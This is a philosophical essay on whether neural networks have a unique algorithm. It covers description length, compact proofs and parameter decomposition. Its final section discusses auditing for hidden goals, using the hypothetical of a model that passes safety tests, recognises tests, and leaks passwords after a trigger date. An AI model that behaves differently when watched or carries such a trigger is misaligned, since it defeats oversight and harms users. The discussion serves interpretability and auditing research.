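In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used simplicity to judge whether a pattern is real. On his account, a pattern exists in some data if a description that uses it is shorter than an item-by-item list of the data, even if nobody has found that description. His main example is a picture of black and white bars made of dots, with varying amounts of noise.

Suppose such a picture has 900 dots, and nine of them are the wrong colour. Listing every dot's colour takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. Locating one dot takes about ten bits, so a brief description of the bars plus about 90 bits for the nine exceptions is enough. If a coin toss decides each dot's colour, mentioning the bars saves nothing, and the pattern isn't there.

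This test excludes Putnam's reading of the rock, because anyone who groups the rock's states to suit an automaton has to list what belongs in each group. Two descriptions can still tie. One pattern might take 100 bits to state and 300 for its exceptions, while another takes 250 and 150. Both descriptions total 400 bits, but they count different dots as noise. Dennett held that both patterns would be real and that the choice between them would be up to the observer. He thought that two accounts of what someone believes could likewise predict that person's behaviour equally well overall but make errors on different occasions, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

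Dennett's view therefore separates two parts of the one-algorithm claim, objectivity and uniqueness, because whether a description compresses a network's behaviour can be an objective matter even if several descriptions do it equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression, but point out that a zip file is shorter than the original and explains nothing. They want compressions that help someone understand, and accept that the best one depends partly on the concepts that person already has.

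### Description length

The minimum description length principle turns this idea into a rule. Given some data D, choose the hypothesis H with the smallest total

L(H) + L(D given H),

where L is length in bits. The first term is the cost of stating the hypothesis, and the second is the cost of correcting its errors. A hypothesis that memorises the data has a large first term, and one that ignores the data has a large second term.

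The total depends on the language used to write the hypothesis. The table shows the shortest program for each of the two standard algorithms in each of two instruction sets. Each program must compute its algorithm's intermediate value, 2x or x+1.

| Available instructions | 2x+2 | 2(x+1) |
|---|---|---|
| double, add 1 | double, add 1, add 1 | add 1, double |
| double, halve, add 2 | double, add 2 | double, add 2, halve, double |

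With the first set, 2(x+1) is shorter. With the second, 2x+2 is.

A standard theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. A translator can convert programs from one general-purpose programming language to another, so the shortest descriptions in the two differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the data. For very long data, this difference is negligible in proportion. But rival algorithms for a network may differ by only a few instructions, and a translator can easily be longer than that.

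A defender of the one-algorithm view could measure simplicity in a language built from the network's own operations, weighted sums and ReLUs. A network that doubles first is then easier to describe as computing 2x+2, and one that adds first is easier to describe as computing 2(x+1), which gives a principled way to tell them apart. However, a third network could compute 2x+1 in its hidden unit and then add 1, and it would count as running a third algorithm. Applied strictly, the proposal comes close to treating every difference in weights as a difference in algorithm, as the standard of matching a network's activations did.

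The rule also needs a way to measure errors. Vaintrob remarked that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit the interpretability researcher Nora Belrose with adding that one also has to choose how to measure precision. For example, an account of a language model might predict the model's most likely next word almost perfectly but get the probabilities of rare words badly wrong, and whether that is a small error depends on the measure.

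### Explanations that shorten proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judged explanations by how much work they save in proving that a network is accurate. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no blocks of hidden units, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

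The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. Given 5, 12, 40 and 41, the network puts about 77% of its attention on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40, so it outputs 41.

Each proof combines a theorem with a calculation. The theorem is that, for any network with this architecture, a certain calculation on the weights never gives a figure above the network's true accuracy, so running it on a particular network gives a guaranteed minimum for that network's accuracy. The calculation makes up almost all of a proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measured length by counting arithmetic operations. They compared 102 ways of constructing a proof, including the three in the table.

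| Proof | Knowledge of the network it uses | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | How the network divides into separate paths | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also what the paths do | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16,777,216 inputs. The cubic proof shows that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. It is called cubic because the number of cases to check grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs at each position. The sub-cubic proof saves more work by treating many small numbers together and assuming the worst about them, which is safe because the head puts little attention on them.

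More accurate explanations gave better guarantees. Some of the proofs replace the table of attention strengths with a simplified version in which only the size of a number matters. The closer a network's real table was to this version, the higher the accuracy such proofs could guarantee. In the clearest case, closeness explained 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy between networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's first paper, recommends the method for grading any causal explanation of a network on accuracy and simplicity together.

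A grade of this kind can rule out an account, as it did the coset account of group multiplication, but it doesn't always rank the accounts that remain. The cubic proof guarantees higher accuracy and the sub-cubic proof is about 16 times shorter, so which is better depends on how much guaranteed accuracy one would give up for a shorter proof. The grade also depends on the skill of the person writing the proof. Without one algebraic trick for adding up errors, a sub-cubic proof of about the same length guaranteed an accuracy of only 34.9% instead of 70.2%. The trick works because some quantities in the network barely vary, so it draws on knowledge of the network, but someone could have that knowledge and not think of the trick.

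These proofs also concern only accuracy, which is a property of the input-output function. An explanation helps only by revealing facts about the weights that make the function easier to check. For a network that computes 2x+2, those facts are the same whether one calls the hidden value 2x or a conversion of x+1.

Gross and colleagues found that small errors were the main obstacle to shorter proofs. The table of attention strengths is the product of several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The real errors mostly didn't build up, but they knew no short explanation for this and suspect that in many networks none exists.

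### Taking the weights apart

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, applied the idea of description length to the weights themselves. They looked for a list of parts that add up to a network's weights, with each part as simple as possible and as few parts as possible needed for any one input. A neuron-by-neuron description is accurate, but they consider it too long. If a list met all their conditions, they would feel justified in calling its parts the network's mechanisms.

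They tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons, and recovered those mechanisms with small errors. The method took a lot of computation to run, however. It estimated each part's importance from the network's gradients, which measure how small changes affect the output, and then ran the network with only the most important parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursued the same three properties by instead testing random partial removals of the parts that seemed unimportant.

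In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They use an example to show why the chosen parts must do more than give the right output. Someone could invent a separate part for every text in the training data, which would reproduce the model's output on that text and be switched off for all the others. One more part could make the total equal the real weights. This set of parts would match every output and use one part at a time, but it would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works.

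To exclude such lists, they require the output to stay the same whichever unimportant parts one removes, wholly or partly. The invented parts fail this test because leaving some of them in would interfere with the others. Nobody can check every combination, so during training an automatic search looks for the most damaging ones.

Each part computes one weighted sum of a layer's activations and outputs one fixed pattern, scaled by that sum. The researchers ended up with 9,972 parts in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. The researchers could interpret many of the parts, and they changed the model's emoticon predictions by editing a single part by hand.

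The fit is far from exact. Keeping only the parts marked as important raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The protection against damaging removals was also limited. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for such removals and measured how far they moved the predicted probabilities from the original ones, with zero meaning no change. The difference was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

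Requiring that few parts be needed for each input can make the answer more definite, but it also makes the answer depend on the inputs. For example, if a layer copies two numbers, p and q, one can divide its weights into a part that copies p and a part that copies q. One can also divide them into a part that copies the average of the two numbers and a part that copies how far each lies from it. Both pairs of parts add up to the same weights.

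| Typical input (p, q) | Parts needed if divided into p and q | Parts needed if divided into average and difference |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (3, 3) | 2 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The first division is better if one of the numbers is usually zero, and the second is better if the numbers are usually equal. Neither has an advantage if they vary independently. A defender of the one-algorithm view can accept this dependence on inputs, since the training data are a fact about the network's history and not about the researcher's interests. The tie when the numbers vary independently is harder to accept, because nothing favours either division unless the next layer treats them differently.

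The result also depends on choices that the researchers made for practical reasons. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled, general measure of how simple a part is, and no reason to think that their substitutes are the best. They can combine parts into larger components, but how readily the parts combine depends on a setting that they didn't tune carefully. They are unsure how much protection against damaging removals to demand, because too thorough a search for such removals can exploit random interference and reject a description that seems correct. They suggest considering which removals researchers will actually want to perform. They also concede that one would first have to accept the philosophical claim that networks larger than toy models have true mechanisms.

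A list of parts isn't yet an algorithm. Bushnaq and colleagues draw diagrams showing how strongly one part influences another on a given text, but nobody could use a diagram to calculate the output without running the model. They describe their explanations as incomplete for this reason.

### Whether there is a short algorithm to find

All these standards assume that a network has a description much shorter than its weights. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that we should not expect one. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network and the procedure that trains it to recognise objects. The trained network's millions of weights hold what it has learned about how thousands of things look. Because the world is complicated, there may be no short description of what they contain. Lillicrap and Kording concluded that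 the code is far easier to understand than the trained network, and suggested that neuroscientists should likewise study how brains develop and learn.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the opposite, that people could understand everything important about how such systems behave, given good enough explanations. They call this explanatory optimism. They suggest that the length of an explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights and shouldn't depend on the number of possible inputs. They offer no argument that the conjecture is true, but they think interpretability research can't succeed unless some version of it is.

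The networks trained on modular addition are a clear exception to Lillicrap and Kording's argument, but modular addition has a short mathematical description, unlike recognising objects or predicting text.

The decomposed language model allows a more direct test. Each of its parts takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to write down, depending on the matrix it belongs to. The 205 parts needed at an average position therefore take at most about 800,000 numbers, less than 3% of the 28 million weights in the decomposed matrices. All 9,972 parts together take between 15 million and 38 million numbers. So describing what the model does with one word takes far fewer numbers, on average, than listing the weights, but describing all the parts takes roughly as many.

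That is close to what Lillicrap and Kording would predict, though a better method might find regularities among the parts and shorten the list. One could also reply that an algorithm can be short even if the information it consults is long. A program that looks up words in a dictionary takes a few lines, however long the dictionary is. The network could then still have a compact algorithm, but most of what it has learned would count as data. Programmers usually separate the program from the data in an ordinary computer, but a network's weights serve as both, so someone has to decide where one ends and the other begins.

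### Prediction and control

If neither simplicity nor proof singles out an algorithm, one response is to stop looking for the true one. Pragmatists call an explanation of a network good if it helps people predict what the network will do and change it as they want. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept part of this view, since they let an explanation's level of detail depend on its purpose. Pluralists go further and hold that several explanations can be equally correct because they serve different purposes.

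The pragmatic view explains much of what researchers do. The edit to the emoticon predictions was useful even though nobody had shown that the decomposition was unique. The pragmatic view also gives a reason to reject the lookup table of invented parts, which would predict nothing about a new text.

One objection is that past usefulness can't decide between two explanations that have worked equally well on every case so far but disagree about the next one. For example, one account of a network might be "double the input and add 2", and another "double the input and add 2, unless the input is above 1,000". If nobody has tried a number above 1,000, both accounts fit every observation, but someone who relies on the wrong one will be mistaken about larger inputs.

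But this disagreement is about the input-output function, and running the network on 1,001 settles it. A researcher can run a network on any input and try any intervention, whereas Dennett's observer can't rewind a person's life to see which account of that person's beliefs would have done better in other circumstances. If two explanations agree on the output for every input and the effect of every intervention, a pragmatist can say they are equally good. A realist may still want to know which one is true, but the answer won't help anyone predict anything about the network as it stands.

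The pragmatic view gives less guidance on what to believe before running the test. Most people would bet on the rule without the exception for inputs above 1,000 because it is simpler. That bet is justified only with reason to think that training tends to produce simple functions, or evidence from the weights that the network treats large numbers the same way as small ones. Someone with no interest in the network's true algorithm may therefore still need to know a lot about the internal causes of its behavior to predict well in untested cases.

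### Auditing for hidden goals

The question matters most when a wrong prediction would be dangerous. Suppose two language models give the same answers throughout a safety test. After release, one continues to behave well, and the other leaks passwords whenever a prompt mentions a date later than the test. The models have different input-output functions, but the test didn't include any prompts on which they differ. An auditor who thinks that networks have no algorithms has as much reason to worry about this as one who thinks that each model runs a unique algorithm.

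Nobody can check a network's output on every possible input. The small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and reads up to 512 at a time, which allows more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ different full-length inputs. Good test results are also weak evidence if the model might be able to recognise a test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about a system that may be trying to mislead its users, and conclude that people need reasons to trust it that are based on how it reaches its answers.

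Evidence from inside a network can help an auditor even if it doesn't identify a single algorithm. If the auditor finds weights that connect dates to passwords, the next step is to try prompts that contain both. Two explanations that include this connection are equally useful for choosing those prompts, even if they divide the computation into different steps.

The same reasoning applies to an auditor with two explanations of a model, only one of which includes a step that checks whether the model is being tested. If the explanations predict different responses to a prompt or an intervention, the auditor can try it, watching in the case of interventions for the kinds of false positive that swap tests produce. If they make the same predictions for every prompt and intervention, the extra step makes no difference to what the present model does. It might still suggest how the model would respond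 to further training, which the auditor could test on a copy. In practice, it is hard to find a prompt or intervention for which the predictions differ.

Current methods offer limited help with that. Parameter decomposition estimates which parts of the model matter by running it on a collection of texts. If none of the texts triggers a harmful mechanism, the mechanism will appear unimportant, and the method will have no basis for separating it from the rest. An auditor could still search for the mechanism's weights, since the parts together include them, but nothing would distinguish them from the other weights.

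A compact proof covers every input, but a guarantee about average accuracy can't rule out a hidden trigger. Even the 95.3% guarantee for the tiny networks that find the largest number leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the network might fail, and one is enough for a hidden trigger. Gross and colleagues' method allows other measures of performance, so someone could in principle prove that a model never leaks a password, but small errors accumulate, which would make this very hard for a large model.

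Talk of hidden goals can suggest that a model has a real aim, stored somewhere inside and concealed by its good behaviour, rather than just a function that turns harmful on certain inputs. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this picture in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were responding to the argument that a trained model probably has a bad goal, because a great many goals would lead it to behave well in training for strategic reasons, while few goals are the ones its developers intended. They replied that networks do generalise, although similar counting would imply that they never do, since far more of the functions that fit the training data fail elsewhere than succeed.

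They also rejected what they call goal realism, the view that a system has a true goal over and above its patterns of behaviour. They think attributing a goal to a system is a way of summarising and predicting what it does. If so, a model need not contain a "slot" for a goal, and it makes little sense to count the goals that might fill one.

One reply is that a model can be dangerous without a goal slot. If it behaves well in tests and leaks passwords afterwards, it is dangerous even if "it wants to leak passwords" only summarises its behaviour. This reply is correct, but it doesn't answer Belrose and Pope's first objection, that neither the possibility of harmful functions nor a count of them shows that training is likely to produce one.

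A realist can also hold that a model has a goal without holding that it has a separate slot for one. By Dennett's standard, a goal is a real pattern if attributing it to a system makes the system's behaviour much easier to describe, including its behaviour in untested situations. Two different goals could then be equally real for the same model if they made its behaviour equally easy to describe.

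Experiments can test whether a particular model has something like a slot for a goal. If changing one internal value redirected the model's plans across many unrelated tasks, and the model used that value in ordinary runs, we could reasonably say that the value represents a goal. Finding no such value would count against a stored goal, but it wouldn't show that the model is safe, because many separate habits could produce the same harmful behaviour.
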